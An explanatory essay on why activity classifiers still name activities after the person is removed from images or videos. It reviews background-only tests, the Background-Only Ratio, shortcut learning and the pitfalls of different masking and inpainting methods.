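# Why image classifiers recognise activities after the person is removed, and how to test for shortcut features

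## How a classifier learns to name an activity

An activity classifier is a program that takes a photograph or video and returns the name of what someone in it is doing, such as "brushing teeth" or "playing violin". Many classifiers still return the right name after the person is removed from the picture. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) ran a person detector over a large video collection and coloured every detected person grey. One resulting frame shows a parachute canopy over the sea, which makes "parasailing" easy to guess. In another, the driver is greyed out but the tractor is still visible. A classifier trained only on frames like these correctly named the activity in about 65% of ordinary videos.

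The canopy and sea in the photograph are enough to identify the activity, but this doesn't show whether a particular classifier uses them when the rider is also visible. Using them wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since people also use clues from the surroundings.

### One label from a fixed list

Image classification, in the textbook sense, means giving an image one label from a fixed set. The lecture slides for Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) include the condition "assume given a set of possible labels".

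The usual classifier is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The image goes in as a grid of pixel values and one score per label comes out. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With N labels and scores s₁ to s_N, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N))

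and the classifier's answer is the label with the largest probability.

Training uses a collection of images that people have labelled. For each image, a loss function measures how far the classifier's output is from the label. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. For example, if an image scores 3 for "parasailing", 1 for "kitesurfing" and 0 for "ironing", softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The loss is then 0.17 if the correct label is "parasailing" and 2.17 if it is "kitesurfing". An optimisation algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and goes through the collection many times.

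Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −5, −7 and −8 give the same 84%, 11% and 4% as scores of 3, 1 and 0. This matters when the person is removed from an image, because the image can score low on every label and still get a high probability for one of them. The list has no label for "nothing is happening", and the probabilities of the listed activities must add up to 100%. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a photograph of rocks that a network labels "baseball".

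A developer can partly remedy this by discarding answers whose top probability is low, which Bendale and Boult found to help somewhat, or by adding an "other" class, though nobody can collect examples of everything that might fall into it. Most work on activities has done neither. Shu, Shi and colleagues (2019) note in *ODN* that the field mostly assumes a complete list of categories, known in advance. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports that normalising the scores makes unfamiliar activities harder to detect, as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

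A classifier must choose one of its labels, so it names an activity even for a picture of an empty beach, but this doesn't explain why the name is so often right. With 400 equally common labels, a blind guess is right 0.25% of the time. If accuracy on person-free images is far above that, the images still contain some information about the activity.

### Which pixels carry the label

The training procedure just described does not specify where in the image the evidence should come from. A parasailing photograph has a one-word label and no mark on the rider. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The model gets images and labels, but no information on what makes a bird one or the other. If most of the waterbirds are sitting on water, the model can identify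 most of them by detecting the water.

For any fixed training set, infinitely many functions fit perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which of them the optimiser finds, as Bell and Wang (2024) write in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. One function might respond to a person hanging in a harness and another to a canopy above water. If every parasailing picture contains both features, the two functions can have the same loss.

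People who build datasets make sure that the pictures labelled with an activity show someone doing it. In *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) asked paid workers whether they could see a human performing the named action in each clip, and kept a clip only if at least three said yes. In *Situation Recognition*, Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016) told workers choosing photographs for the imSitu dataset to select only images showing at least part of whoever was doing the action. This is sensible quality control, but it means that the training set has no pictures of an empty canopy labelled "nobody is parasailing", so training never penalises a network for failing to notice that the rider is missing.

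### Terms

The *agent* is the person or animal doing the activity that the label names. In one imSitu photograph, for example, the agent is a bear jumping off an iceberg.

A *residual cue* is anything that still indicates the label after the agent is removed from the image. For "parasailing", residual cues include the canopy, the sea, a shadow on the water, and a grey patch whose outline suggests the agent's posture.

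*Reliance* is the degree to which a model's output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay the same. Suppose an editor replaces the sea in a photo with a car park, leaving the rider and canopy unchanged, and the model's probability for "parasailing" falls from 90% to 30%. That model relies heavily on the sea. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines reliance a little more loosely, as the extent to which a model uses a feature as a basis for its decisions. Zero reliance is not always the right target, because when two features are correlated, even the statistically optimal classifier may rely to some extent on the less informative one. The paper therefore measures bias as the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

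A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the data but isn't the one the developer wanted the model to capture, like the link between grass and "cow". Statisticians use the term more strictly, to mean a correlation without a causal relationship. A correlation that is spurious in this sense can still be quite useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides reasonably well from moonlight even though neither causes the other. Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that apply the causal test. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm. The sea behind a parasailer could easily meet one of these criteria but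 not another.

The source of a correlation also affects whether better data collection can remove it. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces. Waterbirds appear with water in photographs because they spend time on it. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected, and better collection would remove it. Parasailing over the sea is a correlation that exists in the world, so a larger and more representative sample of parasailing photographs would still show a lot of sea.

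A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as "if there is grass, answer cow", that scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. Hermann and colleagues observe that the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, but the terms are worth distinguishing because a spurious correlation exists in the data whether or not a model uses it as a shortcut.

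### Shortcut learning

That definition of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. To illustrate it, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing usable about their shape.

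At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these rules, because the standard practice is to split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so that both follow the same distribution. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Any accidental link between position and shape in the training part will also appear in the test part. Distinguishing the rules takes out-of-distribution data, which differ from the training set in some systematic way. For example, randomising the sizes makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and moving the shapes makes the position rule fail.

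Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into a nested series by which tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training images. Some fit the training images but fail on new i.i.d. ones, which is overfitting. Among the rules that pass the i.i.d. test, shortcuts fail out of distribution, while the intended rule still works. They admit that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though position is clearly not the intended rule for telling stars from moons.

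The same pattern appears in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise cows on a beach and may label a green hillside with no animals "herd of grazing sheep". The hillside closely resembles the parasailing case, except that there were no sheep to remove from the image. For activities, *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition* (2021) gives the example of a model that associates surfing with water and sky, and so would fail to recognise someone making the same movements indoors.

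Removing the agent does not fit this scheme well. Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended solution, and they exclude white noise because it lacks one. A frame of canopy and sea with no rider also lacks one, because the correct answer ("nobody is doing anything") is not among the classifier's labels. A classifier that answers "parasailing" has therefore not failed to generalise in the way the star-and-moon network did. The removal test is closer to another of their recommendations, which is to check whether a model does surprisingly well without the features it supposedly needs, such as a system that answers questions about a film without access to the film. A high score without those features is a strong reason to suspect a shortcut, but demonstrating one still requires a case where the rule gives the wrong answer.

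### The datasets, and why video counts

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets. One is UCF101, which Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) introduced. It has 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 classes, from archery to writing on a board. The clips in each class are divided into 25 groups, and clips in the same group may share a background or actors. If a group appears in both the training and test sets, a model could score well by recognising the background, so Soomro and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups.

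Kinetics-400 is much larger, with 400 classes and at least 400 clips in each. Every clip lasts about ten seconds and comes from a different YouTube video. A clip usually has one label even when two would be correct, such as when someone is texting while driving a car. To find the right moment in each video, Kay and colleagues ran image classifiers over individual frames and cut the clip around the best matches. This presumably biases the dataset towards activities that can be recognised from a single frame.

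imSitu consists of still images, 126,102 of them over 504 verbs according to AI2's *About imSitu*, the page of the institute that hosts it. Each image has a verb and a set of roles, including the agent, the tool and the place. The label is the bare verb, so "clipping" covers both shearing a sheep and trimming a dog's claws. Yatskar and colleagues point out that earlier still-image datasets tended to build the object into the label, as in "cutting vegetables". Kinetics does this too, with "driving tractor" for instance. Where the label names the tractor, it is hardly surprising that a picture of a tractor is enough.

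Two of the three datasets are video, but they are still relevant to image classifiers because a scene is visible in every frame and many video models get little more than a handful of frames. *An Efficient 3D Convolutional Neural Network with Channel-wise, Spatial-grouped, and Temporal Convolutions* (2025) samples 16 frames per clip and describes the background as contributing greatly to recognition on Kinetics-400. Motion also helps, but less than one might expect. On UCF101, *Beyond Short Snippets* (2015) reported 73.3% accuracy for a network working from single frames and 82.6% for one that used 120 frames.

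People do not need the motion much either. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) showed annotators clips with the frames shuffled. The frames alternated between the left and right halves of the screen so that no false movement appeared. Only 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes qualified as needing the correct order, most of them because human accuracy fell by more than 40 points when the frames were shuffled. Accuracy fell most for classes that share their scene and objects with other classes, such as different styles of skiing or dancing, and for facial actions like sneezing.

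UCF101 has similar exceptions. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (2022) trained an image network on single UCF101 frames and found that only the body-motion group had at least five classes below 25% accuracy. *Spatio-Temporal Similarity Volume Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition* (2026) identified eight UCF101 classes that are hard to recognise from one frame. They form four pairs: breaststroke and front crawl, cricket bowling and cricket batting, two kinds of boxing practice, and handstand push-ups and handstand walking. A classifier that sees only an empty swimming pool can narrow the answer to the two strokes but can't tell which is correct.

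## What is still recognised when the person is taken out

A background-only test removes the people from a labelled set of images and measures how well a classifier still recognises the activity. The tester finds each person with a detector, which draws a box round them, or a segmentation model, which marks their exact pixels. The tester then covers the person with a flat colour or uses a generative model to fill the area with plausible content, which is called inpainting. The labels stay the same, so a pool that used to have a swimmer in it still counts as "breaststroke". The tester can then compare the classifier's accuracy on the altered images with its accuracy on the originals and with chance, which is about 1% on UCF101 and 0.25% on Kinetics.

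The tester also has to choose what the classifier trains on. If it trains on ordinary videos, the test measures how much of its normal performance remains without the person. Training it on videos with the people removed instead measures how well everything else in the dataset's videos predicts the label. This second result can differ widely from the first, but is easily misquoted as describing a classifier trained on ordinary videos.

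### Blacking out the centre of the frame

In an early version of the test, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016), in *Human Action Recognition without Human*, used a network with two streams. One reads the frames and the other reads optical flow, meaning the apparent movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. They blacked out the area around the centre of every frame in the UCF101 test videos and ran the network without retraining it. They also did the reverse, keeping the centre and blacking out the rest. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

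| Input | Frames stream | Motion stream | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 74.86 | 80.33 | 84.30 |
| Centre only | 51.26 | 40.50 | 56.91 |
| Centre blacked out | 45.33 | 26.80 | 47.42 |

The network's 47.42% accuracy after the blackout is far above the 1% expected by chance, and not far below the 56.91% it gets from the part of the picture where the person usually is. The motion stream was more accurate than the appearance stream on full videos but much less accurate after the blackout, so most of the remaining accuracy comes from how the place looks rather than from movement.

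The blacked-out area stays in the same spot, so a gymnast who runs across the shot will come out from behind it. He et al. checked for this, but their wording is ambiguous. They report 1,114 "partial images without a human" among 3,783 videos (29.45%) and no "complete" ones. This probably means that part of the person stayed visible in 1,114 videos and the whole person in none. It could also mean that the mask hid part of the person in 1,114 videos and the whole person in none, which would be much worse.

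On the kinder reading, visible people can't explain the whole result. Even if the network classified all 1,114 videos correctly, they would account for only 29.45 of the 47.42 percentage points. The remaining 18 points would have to come from the other 2,669 videos, which means an accuracy of about 25% on videos with nobody visible. On the harsher reading, visible people might explain the whole result, so the experiment is better treated as a first hint.

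### What the network uses and what the dataset gives away

Weinzaepfel and Rogez did follow the person, with grey boxes that moved from frame to frame. They also made the opposite version of their Kinetics videos, with everything outside the boxes painted over, and then trained and tested the same kind of network on all three sets of videos. It was a 3D convolutional network, whose filters span several frames as well as an area of the picture. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

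| Training videos | Tested on originals | Tested with people masked | Tested with background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 74.5 | 38.7 | 45.7 |
| People masked | 65.7 | 63.9 | 41.8 |
| Background masked | 65.8 | 45.7 | 65.3 |

The top row shows the results for an ordinary network. Masking the people cuts its accuracy from 74.5% to 38.7%, which is still about 150 times chance.

The 65.7% in the row below reflects the Kinetics dataset. Masking the people during training lowers accuracy on ordinary videos by only 8.8 points, so scenes and objects are enough to predict most of the labels, whether or not an ordinary network makes full use of them.

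An ordinary network seems to use less of the context than it could. It scores 38.7% on the same masked videos, while the network trained on masked videos scores 63.9%. The ordinary network may have learned to use people and neglected some of the context, or the grey boxes, which it never saw in training, may have disrupted its predictions. The other network may also have learned to use the boxes themselves as clues, since a box still shows where the person was and how much room they took up. The table doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributes, so 38.7% is only a rough measure of how much an ordinary network gets from context.

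The most surprising result in the table is the 41.8% scored by the network trained without people when it was tested on videos that show only the boxes around people. This network can hardly be recognising bodies. But the boxes are rectangles, and Weinzaepfel and Rogez point out that a box around a slalom skier is full of snow, and that an object in use is usually close to its user. Masking the background therefore leaves more than the person, and the 45.7% in the top row overstates what the ordinary network can recognise from bodies alone.

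Hiding the people during training raised accuracy for some classes. The largest gain was for building a shed, from 74.5% to 85.1%. Long jump rose by 10 points, driving a tractor by 8.5, and riding an elephant, tying a knot and playing basketball by 8 each. Changing oil, planting trees, peeling potatoes and parasailing gained about 6. Weinzaepfel and Rogez explain this by saying that some scenes and large objects are enough to identify the activity, which fits the tractor and the elephant. These gains are uncertain, however, because Kinetics has only about 50 validation videos per class, so 6 points is three videos and the shed's 10.6 points is five. They are also the ten largest gains among 400 classes, and a few classes would improve by that much through luck.

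### Seventy-four models

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky ran the largest background-only test of activity classifiers in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (2022). Their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) uses a segmentation model to find each person's outline, then fills the hole by inpainting. Anything the person is holding counts as background, so the mug stays in a video of someone drinking coffee. They ran the toolkit on the Kinetics validation set and tested 74 publicly released models of 14 designs, all trained on ordinary videos.

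To compare models of different quality, Chung and colleagues define the Background-Only Ratio:

Background-Only Ratio = accuracy on agent-removed videos / accuracy on original videos

One version of SlowFast, a network that processes a video at two frame rates at once, scored 76.61% on the original videos and 53.46% with the people removed, a ratio of 0.698 (53.46 / 76.61). The other models are similar, with ratios from 0.665 to 0.726 in the paper's main results. More accurate models don't have clearly lower ratios. Pre-training one large network on a much bigger video collection raised its accuracy on the originals from 77.6% to 82.4%, and its ratio went from 0.70 to 0.72.

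Chung and colleagues also looked for design choices that affect the ratio. TSN, a simple design that does little to model time, had ratios of 0.679, 0.683 and 0.694 when trained on 8, 5 and 3 frames per video. Another design, TSM, had a ratio of 0.703 when its frames came from one short stretch of the video and 0.675 when they were spread evenly across it. Their explanation is that a network given fewer frames, or a narrower window, receives less information about movement and so learns less about it. This is plausible, but the differences are tiny. Going from 8 frames to 3 changes the ratio by 0.015, which at TSN's accuracy is about one percentage point. They also did not retrain any models, and they say they can't guarantee that the released models match in every other setting.

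How the tester removes the person makes a much bigger difference. The ordinary network of Weinzaepfel and Rogez, also trained on Kinetics, has a ratio of 38.7 / 74.5 = 0.52. Its architecture differs from those in HAT, but none of those has a ratio close to 0.52. Grey boxes hide the mug as well as the drinker and look like nothing in the training data, while inpainting along the person's outline leaves the mug in a fairly normal scene. A Background-Only Ratio therefore depends on both the model and the removal method, so ratios from different methods are not comparable.

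More recent work extends the finding to other kinds of model. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) found that models built on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, were less accurate on Kinetics when the backgrounds were masked. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, found a bias towards the background in every family of models they tested, including models that answer questions about videos.

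### Why the ratio is not a share

A ratio of 0.7 is not necessarily a share of the accuracy, though Chung and colleagues read it as one when they write that "around 70% of the accuracy is coming from the non-human regions". *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) later cites the figure as the part of model performance "attributable to static cues".

A classifier may be able to recognise an activity from either the person or the background, so its Background-Only Ratio can't be read as the share of its accuracy that comes from the background. Consider a classifier that answers "parasailing" if it detects either a rider in a harness or a canopy over the sea. It is still right when the rider is removed, and also when the canopy and sea are removed instead. Its Background-Only Ratio is 1 and so is the matching ratio for the person alone, but the background and the person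 can't each supply 100% of the accuracy.

These ratios can't be read as shares of a model's accuracy, although HAT's happen to add up to one. On videos that show only the person against flat grey, the 74 models score around 20%, a ratio of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 when the person is removed. In the Mimetics table, the ordinary network scores 38.7% with people masked, 45.7% with the background masked and 74.5% with everything visible. As shares, that would be 52% from the background and 61% from the person, or 113% in total. He and colleagues' results give 56% and 68%, or 124% in total.

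The excess arises because the cues overlap. If covering part of a video rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, then at least 84.4 − 74.5, or about 10%, of the Kinetics videos must be recognisable from either part alone. Some of this overlap comes from snow that appears both inside and outside the box.

None of this shows that the models avoid shortcuts. A ratio of 0.7 means that accuracy falls by 30% when the person is removed, and in HAT it falls by about 70% when everything except the person is removed. This much larger loss is better evidence that the models rely heavily on the background, although a person on flat grey, with the mug also removed, is an unusual input.

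An experiment with human viewers shows how little we can learn from the Background-Only Ratio alone. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025) showed 28 people short videos of 50 activities, each in three versions: with the body removed and the gap inpainted, with only the body on a black background, and complete. Viewers saw the body-free versions first, so they couldn't recall the answers from the complete ones. They chose from five labels, so chance accuracy was 20%. The experiment also tested a standard image network, trained on complete frames, on the same choices.

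| | Complete | Body removed | Body only | Background-Only Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.43% | 76.29% | 93.93% | 0.78 |
| Network | 52.50% | 40.00% | 20.00% | 0.76 |

The two ratios are practically equal, but people recognise nearly everything from the body alone, while the network's score on bodies is exactly chance. We would expect a high score without the person both from a viewer who understands both cues and from a network that has learned only the background, and the body-only videos distinguish the two. Judged by the ratios alone, people would look slightly more dependent on the background than the network, and more dependent than any of the models in HAT's main results.

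The ratio also isn't corrected for chance. This hardly matters with 400 classes, but with five choices a classifier that learned nothing would get 20% on both kinds of video, and so a ratio of 1. One remedy is to subtract chance accuracy from both accuracies before dividing, which gives 0.72 for the people and 0.62 for the network.

Brookes and colleagues tested networks on videos of wild chimpanzees without having to erase the animals. They used 5,070 pairs of videos, one with a chimpanzee and one without, taken by the same camera and usually less than an hour apart. They trained some networks only on the empty videos, labelling each video as its partner was labelled, and then tested them on videos with chimpanzees. This test is similar to the one behind the 65.7% in the Mimetics table, and it measures how much the surroundings reveal about the label.

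Because one video can show several behaviours, Brookes and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision. For each behaviour, they ranked all videos by the network's score. Average precision is high if the videos that show the behaviour are near the top. They then averaged this precision across behaviours. As a baseline, they used a dummy classifier that receives no video and uses only how common each behaviour is.

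When training and test videos shared cameras, the best network scored 51.5 after training on footage with chimpanzees and 32.7 after training on empty footage, while the dummy scored 14.7. The ratio of the empty-footage score to the chimpanzee score is 0.64, or 0.49 after subtracting the dummy's score from both. The background, such as a forest with a termite mound, is still quite informative about what a chimpanzee will do there, but less so than the unadjusted ratio suggests.

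The weakest network scored 18.1 on cameras that were new to it after training with chimpanzees, and 18.3 after training without them. The dummy baseline scored 14.9, so neither version had learned much that carried over to a new place. The ratio of the two network scores is slightly above 1, which looks like total dependence on the background, but it means very little when both scores are this poor.

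### Photographs of activities

For single photographs, one of the few measurements is a by-product of work on gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) wanted classifiers whose outputs reveal less about whether a picture shows a man or a woman. They compared their method with simply blacking people out.

On imSitu, the network scored a mean average precision of 41.02% on the original photographs. Blacking out faces lowered this to 38.22%, so faces matter little for naming the activity. Blacking out the whole box around each person lowered it to 21.76%, or 53% of the original score. Random ranking would score roughly one divided by the number of verbs, or about 0.2% for imSitu's full list and 1% for a list of a hundred.

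Wang and colleagues present the blackouts as alternative ways to build a less revealing classifier, so the network was presumably trained, as well as tested, on blacked-out photographs. If so, the score of 21.76 shows how much a network can recognise after learning from photographs without people, and a network trained on unaltered photographs might score lower.

A tighter mask would probably lower the score less. Wang and colleagues had no outlines of people for imSitu, but they had them for COCO, a collection of photographs in which the task is to name the objects. Blurring people within their outlines lowered the COCO score from 58.23 to 55.06, blacking out the outlines lowered it to 53.78, and blacking out the boxes lowered it to 47.42. Blacking out the boxes lowered the score more than twice as much as blacking out the outlines, because a box also covers whatever is next to the person,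 which for an activity like "clipping" would often include the clippers.

### Objects without the object

ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, is a large collection of photographs labelled by object, not activity. Classifiers may still recognise the label when the object is removed, and Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Noise or Signal* more thoroughly than any of the video studies. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make ImageNet-9, on which chance accuracy is 11.11%. They then made seven altered versions of the images. In the versions' names, BG stands for background and FG for foreground, meaning the object.

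The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of one network design trained separately on three datasets: the original ImageNet-9; IN-9L, which has about four times as many unaltered images; and the Mixed-Rand version, whose backgrounds are unrelated to the labels.

| Test version | What the image contains | Original | IN-9L | Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unaltered photograph | 85.95 | 96.32 | 73.23 |
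| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over the object | 32.94 | 34.02 | 15.33 |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with copies of the background | 40.54 | 43.60 | 14.62 |
| No-FG | Object as a black silhouette | 42.22 | 55.78 | 26.72 |
| Only-FG | Object on black | 63.23 | 84.12 | 74.89 |
| Mixed-Same | Object on a background from its own class | 73.80 | 89.90 | 71.33 |
| Mixed-Rand | Object on a background from a random class | 53.58 | 75.60 | 71.53 |
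| Mixed-Next | Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.77 | 71.21 | 71.09 |

An ordinary network scores 33% to 42% with the object covered, three or four times chance. Networks trained only on covered images scored 42% to 49% on unaltered photographs, well above chance but far below 86%. On Kinetics, by contrast, training without people lowered accuracy by only 8.8 points, even though the network had to choose among 400 labels instead of nine. Backgrounds reveal much less about which object is in a photograph than scenes and objects reveal about what someone is doing.

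The Mixed versions measure how much the background matters while the object is in full view, which covering the object can't do. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain pasted objects with the same rough edges, and differ only in whether the background fits the object. The ordinary network scores 20 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same. Xiao and colleagues also found that the network classified about 35% of the test images correctly as full photographs but incorrectly once the object was on a random background.

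They then searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network answer with the background's class. That figure is for the worst case; in unaltered photographs, the background turned a right answer into a wrong one only about 3% of the time.

Background dependence varies greatly with training. The network in the Mixed-Rand column scores almost the same on every version with a visible object and close to chance when a rectangle covers the object, but it loses 13 points on ordinary photographs. The same network design trained on the whole of ImageNet, which has a thousand narrower labels, scored 17.8% on Only-BG-T, compared with 43.6% after training on IN-9L. Its accuracy fell by 6.0 points between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, compared with 14.3 after training on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the narrower labels or the larger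 amount of data caused the difference, and found that neither explained much of it.

They also found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy are better at naming images from the background alone, but that their accuracy improves faster on objects with the wrong background. Backgrounds still affect newer classifiers. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, chosen to include both weak and strong ones. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds. In the other half, the 14 that handled the pasting itself well averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest, where chance was 12.5%.

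The effect of the background varies widely by object and scene, so a tester who reports only one average for a whole dataset would miss it. The classifiers that chose the matches scored 51 points lower on an aeroplane in front of a building than on the same aeroplane on plain grey, but less than 6 points lower when it was in front of the sky. For a dog, no background lowered the score by more than about 2 points.

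Some of the score on covered images does not come from the background. Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained only on objects against black, which therefore had no backgrounds to learn from, on images with rectangles over the objects. It scored about 23%, twice chance. The size of a rectangle is a clue to the size of the object underneath, and some kinds of object usually take up more of the picture than others.

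## Removing the person without leaving the answer behind

A background-only test is meant to show what a classifier would answer if the person had never been in the picture. Testers can occasionally find pictures like this. Brookes and colleagues had empty footage from the same forest cameras, and *Spurious ImageNet*, a collection that *SpurLens* (2025) draws on, has 75 photographs for each of 100 object classes that contain cues for the object but not the object itself. But most activity datasets have someone in every picture, so the tester has to edit the person out. Every way of doing this risks leaving traces of the person or removing something else too.

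### Box or outline

A box hides the body's shape, but also anything close to it, such as a tennis racket, a coffee mug or part of the court. The box's proportions can still reveal the posture. A tall, narrow box suggests someone standing, and a low, wide one suggests someone lying down. In a video, the box also follows the person's path across the screen.

Boxes can also miss people. Weinzaepfel and Rogez linked detections from frame to frame, interpolated the box's position where the detector briefly lost the person, and ended the track after ten frames without a match. Anyone the detector never found stayed fully visible.

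Removing only the pixels inside a segmentation model's outline of the person keeps the racket and the court in the image. But filling the outline with a flat colour leaves a silhouette that shows the person's pose. On a tennis court, a silhouette with one arm stretched overhead looks a lot like a serve.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this leakage for objects. They took ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified correctly, and covered each object with a mask that matched its shape. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which destroys the shape but covers the same area. This also uncovers part of the object, so accuracy should rise. If it rises only a little, the network was probably already using the original mask's shape.

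The researchers compared these masks with their own method, layer masking, which makes the network skip the covered pixels at every layer, so the hole's colour and shape have little influence. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black or grey masks than with layer masking. For some classes, such as T-shirts, it even fell, so the network did better with a T-shirt-shaped hole than with part of the T-shirt in view. The mask's colour may have contributed as well as its shape, since obelisks are generally grey and sunglasses black.

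A tester can make a mask's outline less detailed by widening the mask. *Corner Cases* (2025) expands each mask by about seven pixels on every side before inpainting, to avoid edge effects. For a person, a wider margin would cover stray hair and smooth out the shape of the fingers, but it would also start to remove parts of the racket.

### Held objects, shadows and reflections

The tester also has to decide whether to remove objects the person is holding, such as a mug. Chung and colleagues left held objects in. They note that using a box around the person would partly avoid separating people from their objects, but would include some background. Leaving the mug in tests the scene and objects together, while removing it comes closer to testing the scene alone. A tester who wants to know which of these matters would need to run both versions. A mug in mid-air at head height is also a stronger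 clue to "drinking coffee" than a mug on a table, so leaving the object in can preserve some information about the person's posture.

Shadows and reflections usually fall outside the mask. They were a problem for Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), who studied driving models that take camera images and produce a written reason and a planned path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, the team removed the object mentioned in the reason, such as a pedestrian, and checked whether the reason and the path changed. They first had five annotators rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. For removing shadows, reflections and similar effects, ObjectClear scored 4.67, and the other two scored 3.44 and 3.21.

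ObjectClear did better partly because it can edit beyond the mask it receives. The annotators also gave it the highest rating for preserving the rest of the picture, even though editing beyond the mask could alter things the tester wanted to keep.

### Flat colour, blur or new content

Black and grey are arbitrary mask colours, and they can lead the classifier to a wrong label. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a network given black masks often labelled the prairie grouse, a brown bird, "black grouse". It also mistook bee eaters for kites or vultures. Errors like these make the background look less informative than it is.

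Chung and colleagues point out that filling the masked area with the frame's average colour can reveal a green sports field or a blue body of water. This is mainly a problem for the reverse test, in which only the person should be visible, because a background-only test shows the field or water anyway. For their person-only videos, they therefore used the average colour of the whole dataset.

Blurring the person removes too little, because a blurred swimmer still has a visible position and posture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell the labels by eye.

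Inpainting avoids the flat patch, but it fills the gap with whatever the surroundings make likely. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which a generative model may paint back in. Similarly, a model filling the space above a saddle may well add another rider. It could also make less obvious changes, such as completing a half-hidden racket or extending a ski track through the place where the skier stood. The edited picture would then look natural but contain a cue that the tester had created.

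### Missingness bias

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a tester can't give it a picture with a piece missing. If the tester blacks out a region, the network processes the black pixels as part of the image. Jain and colleagues use the term *missingness bias* for the errors that arise when the network responds to the blanked region instead of the rest of the image.

To measure the effect of blacking out parts of an image, researchers divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. ResNet-50 labelled a partly covered flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were covered. When half the squares were blacked out at random, its predictions across the whole dataset were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was covered,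 its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so this test is harsher than leaving a single hole where a person stood. Jain and colleagues found a smaller bias with very large squares. Their experiment on COCO is closer to the activity case. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs and compared a network's lists of the other objects before and after. They kept any part of a person's box that overlapped another object's box, so the other objects were still there. ResNet-50's list changed more than a vision transformer's.

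A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set, so the tester can leave out the patches that contain the person without replacing them. *SpurLens* uses the same method to remove objects from pictures given to models that answer in words. Some change in the lists is reasonable, because a necktie is less likely in a picture without a person, but that applies to both networks. The comparison is suggestive, although the networks differ in architecture as well as removal method.

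Dropping patches can remove too much of the background. Jain and colleagues dropped any patch that the mask touched, which also removed a rim of background around the person. For a tennis player, this rim would often include the racket's handle.

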